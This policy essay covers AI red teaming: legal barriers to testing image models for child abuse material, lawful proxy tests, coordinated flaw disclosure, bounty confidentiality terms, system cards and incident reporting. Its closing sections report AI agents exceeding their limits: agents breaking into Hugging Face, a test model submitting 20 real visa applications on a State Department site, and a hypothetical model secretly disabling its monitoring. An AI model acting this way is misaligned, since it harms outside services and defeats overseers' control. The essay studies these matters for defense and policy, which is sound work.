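Testers in the US had no federal protection as of September 2025, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). The article describes Riana Pfefferkorn's proposal for a narrow federal safe harbor that would let technology companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, said the people doing this work have "one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders have no such limits.

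Congress could create the safe harbor by passing a law, which Pfefferkorn considers the most effective option. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute, much as its 2022 policy protects good-faith security researchers. The president could also issue an executive order. But a later administration can withdraw either a letter or an order, so a company might hesitate to rely on one when testing could create evidence of a serious crime. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn points out that this wouldn't work for large numbers of them.

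State law alone can't protect testers. Arkansas exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but a tester there can still face federal charges. The only group with federal authorization to handle the material was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives reports of it from technology companies.

This uncertainty affects even Thorn, which specializes in the subject. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if the legal risks were clearer. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can legally store and review CSAM. This is much better evidence of a chilling effect than the general statements that failed to persuade the Copyright Office in 2024, because a named organization identified work it avoids for legal reasons.

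In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai were among the companies that committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, even though producing such material is a crime. An Anthropic spokesperson said its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but the company didn't explain how. Few companies discuss their methods publicly. They have a good legal reason not to, but outsiders can't tell a company that tests carefully within the law from one that hardly tests at all.

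US law on possession is less settled than UK law. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images of children, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home. Prosecutors appealed. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, argues that British law leads to a different result. The Wisconsin decision wouldn't help a company much, because it concerned a private home and the judge let a charge of producing the images go ahead.

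Pfefferkorn said that some people in Congress opposed making red teaming safer because it would help large technology companies, which they would rather punish. That is a poor reason to leave a model untested, because it would hurt children more than the company. A better objection is that people who want to make CSAM could pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors, so claiming to be a researcher wouldn't be enough to qualify.

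### Whether a developer is liable for its users' crimes

A developer that avoids the legal risk of testing may increase its risk of liability for what users later make. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines that liability under German law. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user makes CSAM with a downloaded model, then varied details such as who had modified the model and how it was published. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analyzed the scenarios separately, then resolved their disagreements.

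They concluded that the user is normally the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law applies to people, not companies, so that person could be a company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher. The prosecution would have to prove intent rather than carelessness, but knowing that users might make CSAM and accepting that risk could count as intent.

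A charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely if a provider uses state-of-the-art safeguards that reduce the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates. Weak or missing safeguards may show that the provider accepted the risk. A ban on CSAM in the terms of use doesn't protect the provider, and might help the prosecution show that the provider foresaw the risk.

A company that hosts its own model needs up-to-date safeguards each time a user makes a request. For a downloadable model, the safeguards need to be up to date when a user downloads it, rather than when it was first published. A researcher who posted a model in 2024 and forgot about it could therefore have a problem if a user downloads it in 2026.

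Mojica-Hanke and colleagues list red teaming among the safeguards that developers should use, but they don't analyze whether a direct red-team test for CSAM would itself be an offense. A cautious developer in Germany therefore has legal reasons to test its safeguards but avoid the most direct test.

A developer whose model fails a test knows about the problem. If the developer releases the model anyway, a prosecutor could use the test report to show intent. Avoiding tests is also risky under this analysis, because technically experienced people will have trouble convincing a court that they never expected misuse. The safest course is to test by lawful means, fix the problems found and keep records of the tests and fixes.

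This is an expert interpretation that no court has confirmed. The researchers knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach CSAM through the company's internet service. A higher court later overturned the conviction.

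The German analysis also shows that the British defense doesn't protect testers from prosecution in other countries. German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offenses committed abroad, even when no German is involved. They would be unlikely to charge a tester whom the UK government had authorized, but the UK can't promise that they won't. The US is a bigger practical problem. If an authorized tester in London used a model running on a server in Virginia, the image might exist in the US, where the British defense doesn't apply. An international company would need to keep the whole test, including its servers and backups, in the country that authorized it.

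### Lawful substitutes

Without an exemption, developers have to use proxy tests. The best-known method tests adult sexual content and ordinary child-related content separately and never asks for them together. Thorn reasons that a model that has learned both concepts can probably combine them, an ability known as compositionality. Developers should therefore treat a model that can produce both kinds of content as capable of producing CSAM.

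This is a sensible rule for deciding which models need strong safeguards, but it can't show whether those safeguards work. Two models that both know the two concepts would get the same result on the separate tests, even if one blocked every attempt to combine the concepts and the other blocked almost none.

A developer could respond by removing one of the concepts from the training data, but this may not fully work. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from an international research team that automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children. The model could still combine what remained with another concept to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. This harmless, lawful experiment suggests that developers should test a model after cleaning its data.

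Another option is to inspect a model's internals without generating images, using a method that researchers from MIT and Thorn presented in July 2026. This removes the main legal obstacle, because the test can't produce illegal images. It should also be easier on testers, who don't have to look at disturbing images.

But any method of this kind requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on closed ones without the developer's help. It also doesn't test the filters around the model, which may be what stops most users. Researchers also need a way to confirm that a suspicious internal pattern means the model can make CSAM. They could compare models already known from criminal investigations with ordinary ones, but even this may need legal permission. Once the UK's image-generator offense takes effect, possessing a model that someone has adapted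 to make CSAM will generally be a crime, so inspecting one could require the testing defense even if nobody runs it.

The table compares these methods with two others. In a filter test, the developer disconnects the image generator and checks which written requests the filter blocks.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate concept tests | Whether the model has learned both concepts | Whether safeguards stop people combining them |
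| Inspecting the model's internals | Signs of a dangerous ability, without any images | Whether filters outside the model work |
| Filter test with the generator disconnected | Which requests the filter blocks | What the model would do with requests that get through |
| Matching the hashes of known harmful models | Whether a file is a copy of one of those models | New or altered models |

The methods work better together. A developer could use separate concept tests to decide that a model needs strong safeguards, then run the filter test to see how many requests get past the filter. The developer still wouldn't know how often the complete system fails, because the model might refuse some of the requests that the filter missed. In a hypothetical example, if the filter lets through 2% of requests and the model refuses 95% of those, the complete system fails in 0.1% of cases. If the model refuses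 only half, the system fails in 1% of cases. A lawful proxy can measure how many requests the filter misses, but only a direct test can measure the model's refusals with confidence.

### The case for and against an exemption

Developers can assume, without creating any CSAM, that a powerful image generator is probably capable of making it. They need direct tests mainly to find out whether their safeguards work and whether a repair has fixed a known weakness, and this need is the strongest argument for an exemption. The UK government says in its memorandum that developers can't currently tell when safeguards fail or verify that their interventions are effective.

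Testing could produce very few illegal images if testers stop at the first failure. A run of 30,000 attempts creates none if the safeguard never fails, and stops after one image if it does. Ten rounds of testing and repair would produce at most ten. This strict stopping rule caps the expected harm, whereas in most dangerous tests it grows as testing becomes more thorough.

The cap depends on software that recognizes a failure immediately. AISI lists reliable detection of CSAM in outputs as an unsolved problem. If the detector misses half the failures, a test of a weak safeguard will produce two images on average before it stops, and sometimes several more. Testers would also have to set the generator to make one picture at a time. These problems are manageable, and the regulations could include both precautions as conditions.

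The first argument against an exemption is that testing can wrong real children. A synthetic image may copy a real child's likeness, and the tester may be unable to tell whether the model's training data contained pictures of real victims. Those children never agreed to take part. Deleting the image quickly reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't undo its creation. Creating even a few such images is a serious moral wrong, so testers should try every lawful substitute first.

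An exemption would also give some people legal access to the material. Background checks and named authorizations would keep out most impostors, but even organizations that screen carefully can hire someone with bad motives. Testers may also suffer psychological harm. Automated detection and deletion would help with both problems, because in most tests no person would need to see the material.

It is also unclear how much crime the tests would prevent. According to the UK government's announcement, reports to the IWF of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page, and the number of images and videos fell by 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560, although more of them were in the most severe category. But the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025,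 a 26,385% increase, which implies only 13 the year before.

The problem is clearly getting worse, but these figures don't separate images made with popular commercial services from those made with models that offenders had modified. The factsheet describes offenders retraining ordinary models on abuse imagery and selling the results. Testing safeguards won't stop someone who has downloaded a model and removed them. Testing could still help developers of open models learn which protections survive modification, but the benefit is more certain for services that a company hosts and can fix.

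A narrow exemption seems justified for testing the safeguards of widely used models if the tester has already tried the lawful substitutes. The UK's approach of authorizing a few organizations suits this harm better than a general safe harbor, though a general one would be better for tests of insults or stereotypes. The main weakness of the UK's approach is that developers might end up testing only their own products. To avoid this, the minister should authorize at least one body, such as a charity, that doesn't depend on developers for money and can publish whether a model passed, but nothing else.

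Independent testers would remain outside the exemption and shouldn't try to confirm a suspected flaw of this kind themselves. If someone notices signs during other work that a model would produce CSAM, the safest course is to stop, get legal advice about anything already on their computer, and report the suspicion without attaching any output.

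## How outside testers report the flaws they find

Except when a flaw involves child sexual abuse material (CSAM), reporting it without evidence is nearly useless, so the tester has to decide who should see the evidence and when. Computer security researchers have spent about 30 years developing a routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. They report the problem privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. AI companies have adopted this routine, but it often doesn't suit AI flaws.

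### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

The routine usually has five steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the company a description of the vulnerability and instructions for reproducing it.
2. The company's staff check that the problem is real and judge how serious it is. Security teams call this triage.
3. Engineers write a fix and distribute it to users.
4. Meanwhile, the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period.
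5. The researcher or the company publishes the details.

The agreed wait before publishing a flaw is typically 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The delay protects users who don't have a fix yet, and the deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. After publication, the flaw may get a number in a public catalog managed by MITRE, a US nonprofit, so that anyone who runs the software can check whether it affects them.

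If the company rejects the report, the researcher can publish it anyway and argue the case in public. If many companies' products share the vulnerability, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them. The US Food and Drug Administration now requires this disclosure process of medical device companies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires it of software manufacturers.

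Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it can also work for AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. But that flaw was much like an ordinary security leak, because it exposed data that should have stayed in the model.

### Where AI flaws break the pattern

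A report about an AI flaw is often a statistical argument, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time and every model makes some mistakes. An ordinary software vulnerability, by contrast, works whenever the conditions are right. Cattell and colleagues compare an AI model to a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email isn't useful, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it would be valuable. A tester who keeps only the model's failures can make a good model look bad.

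Companies can set a minimum success rate for the attacks that testers report. OpenAI, for example, requires that hidden text hijack a user's agent at least half the time. This makes triage easier, but it excludes some serious attacks. If 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden text that works 5% of the time, it will hijack about 500 of them.

There may also be no clean fix. Engineers might have to retrain the model, add a filter or stop offering the model for some purpose, and later retraining can bring the flaw back. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. One reason Google gave for rejecting jailbreak reports was that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". A company can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so a tester may be unable to reproduce an earlier finding.

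An attack that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, because developers train similar models in similar ways. In that case, one company's fix protects only its own customers.

Finally, the company may deny that the behavior is a flaw, a dispute that rarely arises over a stolen password. Piao and colleagues found seven companies that excluded some AI problems on the grounds that the model was behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, referred to "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

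### The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues want to settle such disputes by comparing the model's behavior with what its developer has said about the model. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design, so not all unwanted behavior counts. The developer would state the intent and scope in a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it works.

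The intent section states the model's purpose, with measurable targets where possible. For example, an image generator might be meant to show people in particular careers at US demographic rates. A developer that wrote this down would have set a target for the surgeon test before anyone ran it. The scope section lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year, so testers don't waste time reporting them.

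A tester would submit sample inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The developer would first check whether the samples support the claim, then whether the claim describes a real violation. If the developer rejected the report, the tester could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential company data without showing it to the tester, which would help if the developer argued that the samples were unrepresentative. The developer would add accepted samples to its own tests and rerun them on later versions in case the flaw returned.

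The main weakness of this plan is that the developer writes the model card, so a company that promises little leaves testers few violations to report. Cattell and colleagues themselves describe one model card from the French developer Mistral as too sparse for the process. They propose a "common use" rule to limit the problem. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something the card doesn't mention, such as medical questions, the developer would have to add that use. But at first the developer would also define "enough".

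They also expect testers and companies to settle most reports without the panel, as happens in computer security. That seems optimistic, since they themselves argue that people disagree more about AI flaws than about security vulnerabilities.

### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

The proposal was tried at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial from the developer's side. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model meant to catch harmful requests and answers. The organizers deliberately wrote unachievable claims into the model card so that testers would have plenty to disprove. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

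The adjudicators asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. They sent most reports back at the first check. The most common problem was that the tester had found one more example of a known type of failure instead of showing a pattern.

One security engineer submitted a series of single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the adjudicators rejected them. The adjudicators then introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. The smaller reward encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks, so the adjudicators stopped paying it at the end of the first day. The engineer was annoyed again, but he learned to demonstrate patterns and left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They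 recommend that companies reward single examples but limit how many they pay for.

A second participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card seemed to allow this use, so the organizers changed the card to rule it out. McGregor and colleagues say the change substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the mistake of lawyers who cited chatbot-invented cases in court filings. This probably overstates the effect, because the model itself was unchanged and people who ask a chatbot for legal advice are unlikely to read its model card first.

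The reports also revealed a mistake by the organizers, who had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than they realized. This made jailbreaks easier, but participants couldn't see the setup, so they couldn't tell which part had failed. Developers therefore need to document the whole system people use, including its filters.

The software recorded every prompt and answer, so testers couldn't hide attempts that produced nothing. A company that hosts its own model could check its logs for unreported attempts.

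The exercise was a weaker test of the appeals process. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the adjudicators came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their side. The adjudicators also dealt with an unusually uniform group of testers, mostly hackers attacking the filter, whereas a company with millions of customers would get reports about medicine, religion and foreign law. McGregor and colleagues suggest that such a company consider banning any use it can't judge reports about, though few companies are likely to go that far.

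### Reporting channels in 2026

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 AI companies they examined had no public channel for reporting flaws. Among companies that supply models, only 8% lacked one. Another 21 of the 264 companies had only an email address or something similar. These figures are from 2025, so some companies may have added or improved channels since.

Elsewhere, the difficulty is choosing the right channel. Anthropic takes reports of security vulnerabilities through its bug bounty and reports of jailbreaks through a separate email address. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. OpenAI has a security bounty, a safety bounty, a form for reporting bad content and a private program for biological risks. Its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, so a report sent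 to the wrong one can still reach the right one.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI companies, security agencies, public databases of AI incidents and others. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and only one gave guidance about child sexual abuse material. The people who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center asked about this.

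Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both, so testers have to notify each company themselves. In its 2025 disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company. Some of those companies may not have a form for such reports.

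Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Majumdar and colleagues favor a central service that would let companies subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report about one of its Llama models.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool along these lines, also called FLARE-AI. The tester fills in one form with six required fields, and the tool produces a report that computers can sort. The tester can download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool blocks the submission and explains which authorities to contact. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves.

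FLARE-AI seems a clear improvement for testers, and several of the organizations consulted have agreed to connect their systems to it. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't make a company act on a report, and easier reporting could add to the backlog at companies that already struggle to keep up.

### What companies let testers publish

Companies are fairly relaxed about publication when the flaw is an ordinary security vulnerability, and much stricter about jailbreaks found in their private programs.

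| Program | Terms on publication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty, May 2026 | Testers may publish, but should coordinate the timing and wait for written confirmation |
| OpenAI, security bounty, July 2024 version | Testers wait for authorization, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Testers need express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even a resolved one |
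| OpenAI, biology bounty, April 2026 | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |

In its security bounty terms, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only" that they coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even that the vulnerability exists until Anthropic confirms in writing. The terms set no deadline for that confirmation, so Anthropic could block publication by withholding it. A tester who publishes without it risks losing Anthropic's promise not to sue, which covers only people who follow the policy. OpenAI did not guarantee its 90-day goal, but the goal gave testers a date they could cite.

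The private programs offer large rewards but require more secrecy. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward for biology jailbreaks from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and made the program permanent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) makes every finding confidential, so a participant apparently couldn't even announce that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic may publish the data participants submit, but participants need its permission to publish that data themselves.

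The terms of Anthropic's two bounty programs also conflict in spirit. In the security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, but participants in the model safety bounty may not reveal a jailbreak outside the program without consent. Read literally, this rule prevents a tester from warning OpenAI about a method that works on both companies' models. Anthropic could pass on the warning itself, but the terms don't require it to.

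Contracts for hired testers are harder to compare because companies seldom make them public. The bounty agreements suggest checking whether a contract requires secrecy about the existence of a flaw as well as the method, whether that secrecy ever ends, and whether the tester can warn other affected companies.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* doesn't commit it to strict timelines and, in some circumstances, allows it to tell the public or a government agency without the software maker's consent. Anthropic's bounty terms contain no such exception for outside testers.

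Companies can loosen their confidentiality rules, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for Project Glasswing, whose partners use the company's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in software. Quartz (2026) reports that partners previously had to keep findings inside the program but can now share them with regulators, other companies or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure standards. The partners were looking for flaws in software rather than in Mythos, so the change doesn't set a precedent for disclosing jailbreaks, though the same approach could work for some jailbreaks.

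### Publishing the full method, a summary or nothing

A tester who is free to publish can release the full method in enough detail for readers to repeat it. The tester can instead publish a summary that gives the systems affected, how often the attack worked, what harm it could do and whether the company has fixed it, or publish nothing and leave the matter to the company.

The first argument for openness is that other defenders can learn from the method. Since companies rarely share reports, publication may be the only way a small developer finds out that its model has the same flaw. Publication also lets others check the claim, which matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a few striking examples prove little.

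The third argument is that publicity makes companies act. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure greatly sped up the release of software fixes. Private reports can be easy to ignore. Piao and colleagues mention a research team that warned several companies about a flaw in their commercial language systems but got little response. Most of the companies hadn't fixed the flaw at the time.

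The case for restraint in publishing flaws is that attackers can use the details too. A jailbreak may be only a few lines of text, so copying it can take less skill than exploiting a typical software vulnerability. The usual 90-day delay before publication makes sense only if the company can fix the flaw, because otherwise the delay just postpones the harm.

But when nobody can fix a flaw, there is also a reason to publish something about it, because customers may be relying on a safeguard that doesn't work and can't take precautions if they don't know. A summary warns them without giving attackers instructions. Readers of a summary have to trust the tester, but an independent expert could examine the full method privately and confirm the result. If the method is already circulating on social media, keeping it out of a paper protects hardly anyone.

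Publishing a summary is therefore a sensible default for most jailbreaks. The tester should publish more if the method is harmless or already well known, and less if even a summary would help an attacker.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a tester sends a hiring tool pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and finds that the tool rejects older applicants more often. Publishing the full method creates little danger, because anyone who repeated the test would only confirm the bias.

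If 3,000 older people a month apply through the tool and it wrongly rejects an extra 5% of them, a 90-day wait before publication means about 450 more unfair rejections. The company should get a chance to check the data, since a false accusation would also be unfair, but a few weeks should be enough. It shouldn't be able to delay publication until it has retrained the tool. Employers can stop using the tool in the meantime, which would protect applicants sooner than any patch.

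The tester should hold back some of the invented applications. If all of them were public, the company could adjust the tool to treat those particular applications fairly and leave the bias in place. The tester could use the hidden ones to retest the tool and check whether the bias remains.

The company might reply that the difference is within its stated margin of error. Under the 2024 proposal, this could defeat the complaint if the model card allowed for such a margin. The tester should publish anyway and include the company's answer. Employers, applicants and possibly courts should decide whether a 5% gap is acceptable, and a company can't settle the question by allowing a wide margin in its model card.

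### A method that works on many models

If a tester finds a jailbreak that works on models from eight companies, they should tell all eight privately, through a coordinator if possible, and set one publication date for everyone.

Waiting to publish a flaw until every affected company has fixed it would be a mistake. If eight companies are affected and each has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all eight do so is only about 17%. The slowest company would effectively decide when the public hears about the flaw. A fixed publication date avoids this, but some models will probably still be vulnerable on that date.

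The tester should publish a summary on the disclosure date but withhold the working method. The summary should name the companies that haven't fixed the flaw, since their customers need the warning most and the embarrassment may lead those companies to fix it sooner. Researchers who work on defenses could get the method on request, after the tester confirms their identity.

The tester could publish more once the hosted models are safe. Open-weight models complicate this, because people who have downloaded a vulnerable version may keep using it for years, and the developer can't update it for them. That hardly matters if the jailbreak only produces insults, but if it gets the model to help with serious crimes, the tester may never be able to publish the full method safely.

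### Dangerous biological text

In the third case, a model gives a tester detailed text that appears to explain how to make a biological weapon more dangerous. The tester should not publish the text or the method. The public doesn't need to read the text to understand that a safeguard failed, and one competent reader with bad intentions could do enormous damage.

Even a private report can leak, because an ordinary bounty form may pass through an outside platform and several members of staff. It would be safer to report first that the safeguard failed, without attaching the output, and ask the company for a secure way to send the rest. The tester also shouldn't send copies of the output to other developers to find out whether their models have the same problem. A warning about the type of failure would let those companies run their own tests.

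Confidentiality agreements are easiest to defend in cases like this one, but they can still be broader than the danger requires. Once the company has fixed the flaw, disclosing that the safeguard failed in March and worked again by May would give attackers almost no help, and it would give customers and regulators important information about the safeguard's reliability. A better agreement would keep the method and the text secret permanently but let the tester reveal the failure once it is fixed, or after a set period if it isn't. A government body with suitable experts, such as the UK's AISI, could verify the tester's account.

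## What companies publish and what their staff may say

An outside tester can often choose whether to publish a summary of a flaw, but a developer that runs or commissions a test usually decides how much the public learns. The developer's employees may know far more than it publishes. In October 2026, three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

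### What readers can check in a system card

A system card accompanies a new model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use such evidence to argue for a conclusion about whether a model is safe enough to use. A risk report can cover a model that the company uses only internally. Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts of the tests they ran.

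OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 dates from August 2025, but readers can ask the same questions of newer cards. OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers and experts had spent over 9,000 hours attacking the model and its safeguards, an average of about 22 hours each. Volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 had less than an hour each.

In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in fields such as defense, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. They compared answers from GPT-5 and an older model, o3, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's answers safer about 65% of the time. This is decent evidence of improvement, but it doesn't measure how often either model fails. Testers could prefer one model 65% of the time even if both were very safe or both were dangerous.

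In another exercise, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT with hidden instructions. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. The other 37 may have been duplicates or trivial, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

The UK's AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this in its system card and wrote that it was fixing the problem. It sensibly didn't publish the jailbreak method. Customers couldn't tell from the card whether the fix worked.

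| Item in the GPT-5 card | What OpenAI published | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the red team | Over 400 people and 9,000 hours | No |
| Fairness test (BBQ) | Scores | Mostly, because the questions are public |
| Violent attack planning | How often testers preferred each model | No, without the conversations |
| Hidden instructions | 47 findings, 10 of them notable | Partly, by attacking the product |
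| AISI's jailbreak | That it existed and a fix was under way | Only with AISI's or OpenAI's help |

Readers of any card should also look for the number of attempts behind each score. A score of 99.5% safe behavior could mean one failure in 200 attempts or 100 in 20,000. The second result is much more precise and gives engineers 100 failures to study instead of one. A card should also specify which version of the model the testers used and whether its safeguards were on, since a company may keep changing a model until release.

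California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal weight. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets developers cut material from required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator could check later whether a cut hid a dangerous method or merely an embarrassing result. Ordinary readers can't, so it helps to let outside reviewers comment on the cuts, as Anthropic planned to do with one of its risk reports.

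### Who controls an outside evaluator's text

An evaluator with inside access usually has to accept some control over what it publishes. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public report. METR disclosed these terms and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. METR could see the model's written reasoning and received answers to questions about how OpenAI trained it, access that ordinary customers do not get.

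For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in a year later, OpenAI could remove non-public information. In principle, this is a weaker power than approving the whole text, because it shouldn't let the company change a conclusion, but the two powers can be hard to separate. If an evaluator writes that a monitoring system missed 40 of 100 planted attacks and therefore isn't reliable enough, and the company removes the numbers as confidential, the conclusion remains but looks like mere opinion.

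A better contract would let the company remove only specific kinds of information, such as working attacks or customers' data. The evaluator would mark each deletion in the published text and say whether it agreed. If the company blocked the whole report, the evaluator could still announce that it had finished a test and couldn't publish the results.

These terms wouldn't make an evaluator fully independent. An organization that wants to test next year's model has a reason to soften this year's criticism, even if it has full legal control over what it writes. The European code's promise not to retaliate against chosen evaluators for publishing addresses part of this problem, but a company could still stop inviting a critic and give another reason. SB 53 doesn't give outside evaluators a right to publish.

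### Whether red-team findings count as incidents

Developers must report some failures to the authorities. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* groups New York, Illinois and Connecticut with California for their similar drafting, so a gap in California's definitions is likely to recur in the other three states. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to matter well beyond the state.

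The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline for a first report |
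|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

Most red-team findings aren't reportable incidents under any of these rules. If a tester gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus and then deletes the answer, nobody has been harmed. The same is true if a hiring tool rejects older applicants whom the tester invented. If the tool had rejected real people, the EU rules might apply, but California's wouldn't, because unfair rejections aren't catastrophic.

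California's reporting exception for models that deceive their developers depends on the purpose of the test. If a model secretly turns off its monitoring while a team is measuring how well it writes code, the developer might have to report it. The developer wouldn't have to report the same behavior if the test had been set up to see whether the model would tamper with its monitoring.

Findings can still reach the state, but more slowly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized, combined information about the incidents. The public therefore can't use the summaries or the reports to check a particular system card.

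According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, which suggests that the mandatory reporting systems contributed little.

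*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another example, an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, then disclosed it publicly in October. The applications did almost no damage, but they showed that a test could reach a live government service, which is useful for other developers to know.

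GovAI therefore recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends mandatory independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules about which records companies must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which announced the break-in before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

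Near misses are hard to define. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted, a developer that runs a million agent tests a month and sees one attempt in every thousand would have to file 1,000 reports a month. Officials would soon stop reading them. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the test without permission, whether or not it does any damage. That would cover the Hugging Face and visa form cases but exclude a failed attempt inside a sealed sandbox. A company could log the failed attempts and give the state a monthly total.

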